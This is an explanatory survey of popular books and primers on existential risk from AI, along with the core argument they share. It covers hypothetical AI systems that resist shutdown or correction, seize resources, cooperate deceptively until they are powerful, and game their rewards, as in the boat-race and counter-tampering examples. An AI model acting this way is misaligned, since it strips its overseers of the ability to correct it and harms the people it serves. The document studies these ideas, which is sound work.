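# Introductory books and primers on existential risk from AI

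## The books and primers, and who they are written for

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Until about 2013 people discussed it mainly in specialist papers, science fiction and internet groups. Since then philosophers, physicists, journalists and a few of the scientists behind modern AI have written books and short guides that explain it to readers with no technical training. These introductions range from free five-minute web pages to 350-page books.

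### The basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of *existential risk* in a 2002 journal article, as Khatchadourian (2015) recounts in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*. The term covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but not disasters from which humanity could recover.

Bostrom treats existential risks as a separate class for two reasons. Extinction can happen only once, so history offers no record from which to estimate the odds. He also counts everyone who might live later. In one of his scenarios, trillions of digital minds may someday thrive across the cosmos. If that future has even a 1% chance, he reasons, then cutting an existential threat by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present lives. A reader who gives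 no weight to people who may never exist can reject that calculation, but everyone now alive would still be at risk, which seems reason enough to want the odds checked.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that matches or beats human intelligence at every task. *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, from the Vietnamese news site Znews, gives examples of what AGI could do, from finding treatments for rare cancers to explaining why a smart thermostat won't connect to the Wi-Fi.

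*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess app on a phone can already beat a grandmaster, but it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in law, engineering, persuasion and almost all other intellectual work. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, highlights a comparison that Bostrom borrowed from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, AI might take decades to reach the level of a dull human and then pass the brightest one soon afterwards.

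The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, gave the first formal account of how that last stretch could go quickly. A machine that designs machines better than people do would build a better designer, which would build a better one still. Good called this an *intelligence explosion*. Compound interest grows in a similar way, because the interest earns interest of its own.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A child who is told to clear the bedroom floor and stuffs everything into the wardrobe has followed the instruction without doing what the parent intended. Brundage quotes a more extreme example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips." Older books use the term *control problem* instead. Writers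 disagree about how much alignment should cover. Datta (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a newspaper review that shares its title with the book under review, includes human values and ethics as well as human intentions. An AI that helps a fraudster as instructed is aligned under the narrower definition but not under Datta's.

An *instrumental goal* is something useful for almost any final goal. The Swiss news site Watson gives the example of petrol in *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*: you have to stop for it wherever you want to drive. For an AI, the equivalent might be money, computing power or staying switched on.

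### Who writes them, and in what form

Many readers meet the subject in a *trade book*, a book sold to the general public in bookshops. Researchers wrote several of the best known. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* each have 352 pages, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* has 280, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has 256 in its American edition. Trade books on the subject cost about as much as other new books. Hinton and Barss's *Smarter Than Us*, still on preorder in October 2026, is priced at 32 dollars by its publisher, and Datta gives the price of the Indian edition of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as 999 rupees.

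Researchers can make their own arguments, and they have a stake in them. Journalists and other outsiders write trade books of similar length from interviews and reading. For *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat interviewed both Yudkowsky, who expects disaster, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to a merger of people and machines. A writer who works this way depends on experts who disagree and has to decide whom to believe.

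A trade book's text is fixed once it goes to print, but Barrat's book came out in a second edition after ten years, with an additional preface.

Textbooks are for people who want to study the subject. In *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, the Center for AI Safety recommends its own textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, to "students, practitioners and others". The book, by the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, covers the basics of modern AI, technical safety problems, and the difficulty of getting competing companies and states to act together.

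Free online primers are the easiest to keep current. AISafety.info, an introductory website, has more than 300 short articles and revises them. Copies on other sites are not updated with it. For example, a version of its reading list on a discussion forum still describes Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable*, from 2023, as the latest introduction for laypeople. The equivalent for governments is the International AI Safety Report, which is also free but much longer. A large panel of experts reissues it about once a year.

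### The first books

Popular warnings about intelligent machines predate this literature. Kevin Warwick argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that a machine takeover was almost inevitable, and the astronomer Martin Rees described a range of technological threats to human survival in *Our Final Hour* (2003). Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) was a best-seller with a much more optimistic message.

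None of these authors came from mainstream AI research. Khatchadourian's explanation is that, after a run of disappointments, AI researchers stopped trying to build a whole mind and worked on parts of one, such as vision or speech. They faced so many technical problems that the question of what would happen if they succeeded came to seem remote, even silly, which left people outside the field free to ask it.

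Barrat's *Our Final Invention* appeared on 1 October 2013. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who reviewed it for *The New Yorker*, questioned Barrat's claim that any sufficiently complex goal-driven system will try to preserve itself and gather resources. Marcus pointed out that AI at the time did neither, though he thought Barrat was right to raise the matter. Luke Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* also came out in 2013, and Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* followed in 2014.

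Barrat took the case for existential risk from AI to the public nine months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which AISafety.info credits with doing so first. Bostrom's book is much harder to read than Barrat's, but it made the case respectable.

### How a difficult book became famous

Bostrom was writing about existential risks in general when his chapter on AI outgrew the others, and he moved it into its own file. Oxford University Press published the resulting book, *Superintelligence*, in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. Khatchadourian calls it "a dense meditation". Tom Chivers, in *The Daily Telegraph*, found it hard but rewarding to read. The *Financial Times*'s science editor found the language opaque in places, though at least one academic reviewer praised its clarity.

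On the first weekend of August 2014, a month before the official American publication date of *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported thousands of retweets and favourites, and Newcomb (2014) covered the recommendation for ABC News in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. That month the book was seventeenth on *The New York Times*'s list of best-selling science books. In 2015 Bill Gates said he would "highly recommend" it, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

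Endorsements like these explain how the title became known, but not why busy people opened the book. The timing probably mattered a great deal. From about 2010, a method called deep learning, in which a program picks out patterns from huge amounts of data, began to beat records that had stood for years. Khatchadourian reports that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, said machines would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years, before they could describe the content of an image. The following month, Google announced a system that captioned photographs. Poggio was unimpressed and said that it did not understand what it saw. Still, readers who had just seen an expert's forecast fail so quickly had some reason to listen to Bostrom.

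Bostrom also had academic standing, as the director of an institute at Oxford. By his own account, the subject had belonged to "cranks", and serious academics avoided it for fear of being associated with them. He wrote in the manner of analytic philosophy, with careful definitions and many qualifications. The book is dense, but parts of it are easy to remember and repeat. It opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl chick to raise as a servant and put off the question of how to tame it. Bostrom also compares humanity facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. He was travelling overseas nearly every month to give talks, to audiences ranging from Google to a presidential commission.

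In January 2015 Tegmark hosted a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about AI. The meeting produced an open letter, signed by many prominent people, supporting research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave 10 million dollars for such research. According to Brundage, 1.5 million of it was to go to a center that Bostrom led.

Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) holds Bostrom's *Superintelligence* responsible, more than any other book, for moving concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". That judgement carries some weight because the essay is sceptical of the doom theory itself. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) credits Bostrom's institute with taking superintelligent AI into best-seller lists and the headquarters of the United Nations. This praise deserves less weight because it comes from a friendlier source, and Bostrom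 hosts the book's chapter about him on his own website. Neither account can separate the effect of *Superintelligence* from that of deep learning, which would have alarmed some people anyway.

Many AI researchers stayed unconvinced. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", although he told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement was about time scale. The technology writer Jaron Lanier thought the whole idea was religion in disguise. Yoshua Bengio guessed in 2015 that AI might hit a wall of complexity that keeps any mind, human or machine, from becoming superintelligent. In 2023 he and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of deep learning, signed the public statement, quoted by Datta, that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

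### What the easier books added

Many people now knew that a philosopher thought AI could kill everyone, but few knew why. Brundage complained in 2015 of op-eds that claimed to refute Bostrom by listing things current AI could not do. Bostrom had argued that safety might take decades to work out, so research should begin long before dangerous systems exist. Newspaper readers were unlikely to read a 352-page book to find this argument.

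Brundage also found few concrete proposals for society in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom finished the book before deep learning came to dominate the field, so, as AISafety.info warns its readers, it doesn't cover large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots.

The books that followed each took up part of this. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) begins with a story, then describes a range of possible futures, good and bad. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) was hard to dismiss as an outsider's worry, because he is co-author of a leading AI textbook. He proposed that machines learn what people want by interacting with them, instead of being given fixed goals. Chivers, who had found Bostrom such hard going in 2014, wrote an accessible book, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), about both the argument and the odd community around it. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*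 set AI beside other threats to human survival, and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* showed readers with some interest in machine learning how systems come to pursue the wrong thing.

Armstrong, Ord, Tegmark and Russell all have ties to Bostrom, so the agreement among their books and his is weaker evidence than the number of books might suggest. Armstrong worked with Bostrom, and Ord worked in the same offices, where Bostrom would drop in at the end of the day to leave him with a problem. Tegmark ran the Puerto Rico meeting at which Bostrom spoke, and Khatchadourian describes Russell as one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters within AI.

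ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed what an introduction had to do, because readers had now used the technology themselves. McKee's *Uncontrollable* followed in 2023 and Hendrycks's textbook in 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares's book and Barrat's second on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion*, both came out on 16 September 2025. The 2026 titles include Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* and *The AGI Chronicles* by the technology journalist Kevin Roose, which Znews lists for 8 October. Roose tells the story of the rival companies and explains the science. The headline of CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* quotes his description of the machines as "very intelligent, charming sociopaths". Hinton, one of the field's founders, has a forthcoming book with Barss, under a title that Armstrong used in 2014.

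| Title | Year | Author's profession | Intended reader | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | 2013 | Documentary filmmaker | General public | Self-improving machines could escape control and end the human era |
| Armstrong, *Smarter Than Us* | 2014 | Researcher at Bostrom's institute | Newcomers | Machines that outthink people will hold the power, so people must specify exactly what they want |
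| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Philosopher | Academics and patient general readers | Disaster is the likely default unless someone solves the control problem first |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 2017 | Physicist | General public | AI could lead to utopia, extinction or much in between, and people can influence which |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | Computer scientist | General public and AI practitioners | Giving machines fixed goals is a mistake; they should learn what people want |
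| Chivers, *The AI Does Not Hate You* | 2019 | Journalist | General public | The worries of a small, eccentric community deserve a hearing |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | Philosopher | Readers concerned with humanity's long-term future | AI is among the greatest of several existential risks |
| Christian, *The Alignment Problem* | 2020 | Science writer | Readers with some interest in machine learning | Learning systems pick up goals and biases their makers did not intend |
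| McKee, *Uncontrollable* | 2023 | Policy adviser | Complete beginners | Superhuman AI may be dangerous, and people can act to prevent the worst |
| Hendrycks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* | 2024 | Machine-learning researcher | Students and practitioners | Safety is a problem for society as well as for engineers |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | AI alignment researchers | General public | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone |
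| Barrat, *The Intelligence Explosion* | 2025 | Documentary filmmaker | General public | Generative AI is bringing the dangers of superhuman machines closer |
| Lovely, *Obsolete* | 2026 | Journalist | Anyone with questions about AI, sceptics included | Companies are racing to replace people, and the public can stop them |
| Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* | 2026 | Journalist | General public | The gap between today's AI and AGI is closing fast |
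| Hinton and Barss, *Smarter Than Us* | Forthcoming | AI pioneer, with a science writer | General public | Machines may soon surpass people, who can still shape what happens |

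## The argument they share, step by step

Most of these books make the same argument, though few of them set it out in one place. It has five steps:

1. Machines can become more capable than people.
2. Greater intelligence does not bring better goals.
3. It is hard to specify a goal that captures what people want.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on and to gather resources.
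5. A capable machine with the wrong goal may therefore resist correction, with disastrous results.

Researchers worked out most of this argument in technical papers, with qualifications that books for the general public tend to leave out. Critics often attack the simplified version of a step and defenders reply with the qualified one, so the two sides can argue at length without discussing the same claim.

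### Machines can surpass people

The usual starting point is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He had already used the word "explosion" in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

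James Barrat gives the plain version in *Our Final Invention*. In an excerpt published online, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he points out that other writers usually leave out the opening sentence of Good's paper, which said that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So Good was recommending the machine, while doubting that people would know how to control it without its help.

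Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat got from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

The plain version leaves out how much each improvement yields, and the speed of the process depends on that. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a simple way to write it down:

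rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is Bostrom's word for how hard the next improvement is to find. Suppose the system does the work of improving itself, so that effort doubles whenever its intelligence doubles. If recalcitrance stays the same, every doubling takes as long as the one before. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling, and the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks. The formula then gives infinite intelligence after a year, so it must stop being accurate before then. If recalcitrance doubles each time, every doubling takes twice as long as the last, and there is no intelligence explosion.

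The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the optimistic growth assumptions lack support. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, Bostrom inferred falling recalcitrance from the history of computing, in which hardware and software improved so steadily that machine intelligence seemed to double every 18 months. Thorstad answers that hardware improved at about that pace but intelligence did not. He thinks fifty years of better chips brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

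Research in general seems to follow a similar pattern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, so the same effort produces less progress than it used to. The essay also reports a reply from Erdil and Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still reinforce itself if the returns to research diminish slowly enough. Harder problems matter less if the number of researchers multiplies, and a company can copy AI researchers, unlike human ones.

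Nobody has settled which effect is stronger. Yudkowsky, who takes the intelligence explosion very seriously, wrote a long paper on the returns to self-improvement and called the subject "an open problem" in the title of its last chapter.

Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim of a sudden intelligence explosion, but much weaker against the claim that machines can surpass people. Machines might do so over several decades. The rest of the argument would still apply, but people would have far more time to notice and fix mistakes.

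### Intelligence does not bring good goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can't rely on a very intelligent machine also being wise. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis showed intelligence and the other showed goals, nearly every point would represent a possible mind. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

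The thesis depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man has an ordinary concern for his future pain, except for pain on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be extremely good at planning, for example at finding the best surgeon at the best price for a Tuesday operation without anaesthetic.

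Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understands a moral truth will be moved to act on it. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover that it should treat people well, and then do so. Bostrom replies that even if such truths exist, a machine could plan superbly and yet lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them fully. Its power would still make it dangerous to anyone in its way.

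Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* gives a well-known plain version of the argument, in which the danger comes from an AI's competence rather than malice. Someone who builds a hydroelectric dam may have nothing against ants, but any ants living in the valley will still drown. The comparison is easy to remember and corrects the film cliché of the robot that turns evil.

It also leaves out the words "in principle". Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal we like. He also allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent one that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The dam example illustrates how an indifferent mind might treat people, but gives no reason to expect that anyone will build one.

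This seems to me the wrong place to be confident in either direction, and the literature gives only brief reasons for

 expecting indifference by default. Bostrom's is that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That was a sensible guess in 2012. It is less obvious for a chatbot, which learns from an enormous quantity of human writing and which its developers then train to behave acceptably. Bostrom himself allowed that a machine made by copying a human brain might inherit human motives, and a defender of today's systems could say that learning from human writing does something similar. The comparison is loose, though. A program that has learned to write as kind people write may have picked up their kindness, or only their style.

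### Goals are hard to specify

If intelligence alone doesn't give an AI good goals, someone has to supply them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares this to a company writing a contract for an employee. Just as no contract covers every situation that might come up, no designer can write down in advance a reward that encourages the right behaviour in every situation.

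Stuart Russell's main illustration in *Human Compatible* is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, and his food turned to gold too. In one of Russell's modern versions, people ask a superintelligent machine to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run enough trials at once.

The examples in Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* are less frightening, but they are real. Researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat with many points would be winning. The program found a lagoon where the bonus targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. In an older experiment, researchers wanted a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They rewarded it for getting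 closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on each lap.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a purer case in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Designers tell a chess robot to make its internal count of games won as large as possible. The robot can do this without playing chess, by adding to the counter directly. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by what should happen in the world. That is good advice but hard to follow, because a robot has to learn what has happened through cameras, counters and other instruments, which it may also be able to interfere with.

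Midas gets one wish and can't test it first. Software developers can run a program, see that it is misbehaving and change the reward, which is how we come to know about the boat. The popular examples usually leave out this ordinary cycle of testing and repair. (Asimov's laws of robotics, which McKee discusses in *Uncontrollable*, make a similar point about rules that look complete and aren't.)

A harder objection is that a machine clever enough to cure cancer would surely understand that nobody wanted the tumours. Today's chatbots already handle vague requests quite well.

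Defenders answer that understanding what people want is different from having it as a goal. A lawyer may know exactly what legislators intended a tax law to do and still look for a loophole. Similarly, knowing that its designers wanted it to finish the race would have given the boat program no more reason to do so, because it was rewarded only for points. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers grow modern AI instead of building it, so nobody writes down its goal.

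The reply works, but it changes the problem from finding the right words for a wish to making sure that training produces a system that acts on what people mean, including in situations that never came up in training. The boat and the bicycle are good evidence that a system can score well on a measure of success without succeeding, but weak evidence about how badly things would go with a more capable system, since both failures were obvious and harmless.

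### Most goals make survival and resources useful

Omohundro's chess robot is also the standard example of an instrumental goal. An unplugged robot can't play chess. If a robot's only goal is to play good chess and it can foresee being unplugged, it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody programmed it to fear death.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) extended this reasoning to a list of "drives". Sufficiently advanced systems will try to improve themselves, because a better chess player will win more future games. They will protect their goals from alteration, because a chess robot whose goal is changed to draughts will no longer pursue chess. They will acquire space, time, energy and matter, which help with nearly any goal.

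Omohundro argues that such systems will end up behaving as rational agents, with consistent preferences. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could drive in circles forever, spending money on petrol and ending up no better off. A system that can examine and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove a flaw like that. Bostrom is more cautious. Removing every inconsistency takes effort, and an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping some.

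Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", since it suggests an urge. He notes that people don't have a drive to fill in tax returns, but most do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want. His own version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that certain intermediate goals are useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

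Even a modest goal can lead a machine to keep using resources indefinitely. Suppose a machine has to make 32 paperclips and then stop. It makes them, but it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it checks, then checks again, perhaps with better instruments. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the machine has no other goal and doesn't need to save resources, it never has a reason to stop.

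The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom adds another, which is that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, boiled the case for self-protection down to a single sentence about a chess player that being turned off would stop from playing. He says his nine-year-old nephew understands it and explains it to friends, while adults at his lectures have stood up and shouted at him. A press release distributed by Cision went further and asked, in its headline, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*

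Omohundro's original paper defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The short versions leave out this qualification, so his warning about careless design reads like a prediction that the drives are inevitable. Omohundro was asking engineers to design against them, and he expected his audiences to respond by discussing how.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems group, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the chess positions it searches. Being unplugged isn't a position on the board, so the program can't plan to avoid it. This is right about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro invites the objection by using chess as his example. But his argument requires a system that models the wider world, including itself and the people who could unplug it. A system that books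 travel, writes code and runs other programs comes much closer to that than a chess program does.

### A theorem about power

Arguments like these are informal, and critics have suspected that their proponents are simply imagining machines as people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

They use a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a finite list of situations, or *states*, and a set of actions that move an agent from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

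Their definition of power is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose that the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. More options therefore mean more power. The model usually represents shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave, so an agent that has been shut down has very little power.

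A small example illustrates the theorem. An agent can switch off for good, or go to any one of three rooms and stay there, and only its long-run average reward counts. Each of the four end points has a different reward, so switching off is optimal only if it has the highest. Across all the possible ways to assign the four rewards to the end points, switching off has the highest reward in a quarter of them, and the optimal policy avoids it in the other three quarters. With 999 rooms, the optimal policy would avoid shutdown in 999 cases out of 1,000.

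Turner and colleagues prove that a similar count works in much more complicated environments if they have the right kind of symmetry. In Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost ends the game and leaves the player in a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, the optimal policy avoids immediate death.

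The word "most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the option with more possibilities as favour the other one, with every shuffle counted equally. It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. The paper includes an environment where the route to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal only a third of the time, because for most goals the detour isn't worth it.

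The theorem also assumes that the agent sees exactly which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues say that many real tasks meet neither condition, since real systems see only part of their surroundings and learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over but caution that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

Even if the conclusions do carry over, developers don't choose goals at random. They try to pick rewards that lead to good behaviour, and a count of all possible goals is weak evidence about the few that anyone would pick. Turner and colleagues accept that designers' intentions matter, but argue that it may still be hard to find a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. The argument then depends on the difficulty of specifying goals, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem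 does make it hard to dismiss the argument as pure anthropomorphism, because nothing in the proof depends on human psychology. But it doesn't estimate how often a trained model would avoid shutdown, which only experiments on trained models can do.

### The robot that fetches the coffee

Russell gives a shorter version of the chess robot example: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot sent for coffee has a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch it off on the way, and it might disable its off switch before it sets out.

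Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, examined this in a simple game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can disable the switch and act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by telling the human its plan and waiting for her to allow it or press the switch. The robot's purpose is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If she knows which it is, she will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −10.

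| Robot's choice | If the action is good (probability 0.7) | If the action is bad (probability 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without asking | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore gains 3 by leaving the switch alone, all of it from the 30% of cases in which she prevents a loss of 10.

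In general, a robot serving a rational human never loses by deferring to her, and it strictly gains whenever it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. Her decision gives the robot free information, because she lets it continue only if the action is good and stops it only if stopping is better for her.

If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by deferring, because going ahead and deferring both give 10. If there is even a small chance that she will press the switch by mistake, deferring is worse. With a one in ten chance, deferring is worth only 9, so the robot does better to disable the switch. The coffee robot resists being switched off for this reason, since it is certain of its goal but thinks the person might press the switch by mistake.

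### What the game assumes about the human

The calculation assumes that the human knows what the action is worth to her and always chooses accordingly, but real people make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 7 − 10*e*, which is more than the 4 from going ahead only if she is wrong less than 30% of the time. This threshold equals the robot's own probability that the action is bad, so a robot that is 99% sure the action is good would defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

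Sometimes we would want a robot not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where an off switch within the child's reach would make nobody safer. Their main analysis uses a more realistic kind of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Even then, the robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when the human is more prone to error.

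Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot very unsure of what people want, because such a robot is safe to interrupt but not much use. The more actions it has to choose from, the less useful it becomes, so oversight may be hardest to preserve in the most versatile systems.

Later papers have questioned the game's setup. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out how the robot behaves for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original paper's assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) deals with players who can't see the whole situation. This is a serious complication because a robot that has seen something the human hasn't may expect even a perfectly rational person to press the switch for lack of information.

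Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only by watching whether she presses the switch. If it could find out some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. As it became surer of what she wants, it would have less reason to defer to her. Somebody also has to build the robot to aim at her good in the first place.

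Russell's one-liner about the coffee depends on an unstated condition, that the robot is certain of its objective. He doesn't think resistance is inevitable. *Human Compatible* proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, and the game is part of the case for them. Someone who remembers only the one-liner will know the problem but not the proposed solution, and perhaps not the solution's weak points either.

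### From resistance to disaster

A robot that blocks its off switch is a nuisance, but it can cause a catastrophe only if it can overcome people's efforts to stop it. Turner and colleagues say that their idealised agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", so the danger depends heavily on whether a real AI could do so.

In Bostrom's account, a machine could have two reasons to get rid of us. We might threaten its goal by trying to change it or turn the machine off, and our bodies, and everything we live on, are made of matter that the machine could use for something else. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, for example, would have a reason to get rid of us if it expected to calculate more digits without us.

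Bostrom argues that gathering resources without limit makes sense for a machine with very advanced technology and no serious rivals, conditions that popular versions of the argument seldom repeat. Without that technology, expansion might not be worth the effort. If the machine faces competitors of similar strength, the resources might already be taken, and Bostrom admits that strategy in that case isn't well understood. A world with many AI systems, none far ahead of the others, might therefore be safer than one with a single superintelligence. It might also be dangerous in other ways, for instance if several systems cooperated against people. Estimates of extinction risk differ so widely partly because people disagree about steps like this one.

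Another objection is that machines will have good reasons to cooperate with people. People own the power stations, write the laws and pay for useful services, so an intelligent machine would do better by working with them. Bostrom agrees that this could hold for a long time. But a machine that cooperates only for its own benefit would stop when it no longer benefited, perhaps suddenly, after it had become powerful enough to manage without people.

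This reply makes the argument harder to test. While a machine is weak, we would expect it to behave well whether it shares human goals or is only waiting, so a sceptic can fairly complain that the theory is hard to refute. Part of the answer is to test systems in situations where cooperating no longer benefits them, or where they have no sign that anyone is watching. Bad behaviour in these tests would be strong evidence for the argument. Good behaviour would be evidence against it, but that evidence would weaken as systems became better at recognising a test.

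## Darren McKee's Uncontrollable

Darren McKee wrote *Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World* for people who have never come across the argument that AI poses an existential risk and may not be sure what AI is. He is a senior policy adviser in Ottawa with degrees in experimental psychology and public administration, and he hosts a podcast on science and critical thinking. He has also worked as a foresight analyst, which involves describing several plausible futures instead of predicting one.

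McKee isn't an AI researcher, and a reader complained about this under Doppler's *New beginner-friendly book on AI risk and safety*, a launch notice on a Canadian local news site. Like Barrat, McKee has to rely on specialists to judge how likely a disaster is.

McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023) came out on 17 November as a 354-page paperback. McKee kept the copyright and read the audiobook. A week after publication, he posted *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk* (2023) on an online forum and warned its members that they would find little new in the book. He meant it for their friends and relatives, and for some policy makers. He said there was plenty of good material online, but no up-to-date book wholly about AI safety for readers who knew nothing about the subject, including those with no science background.

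In an interview with Writers N Authors, McKee went further and said that nobody had written a book for a general audience entirely about the risk from advanced AI. Barrat had done so ten years earlier. McKee's claim on the forum is easier to defend, because most of the earlier books predate ChatGPT.

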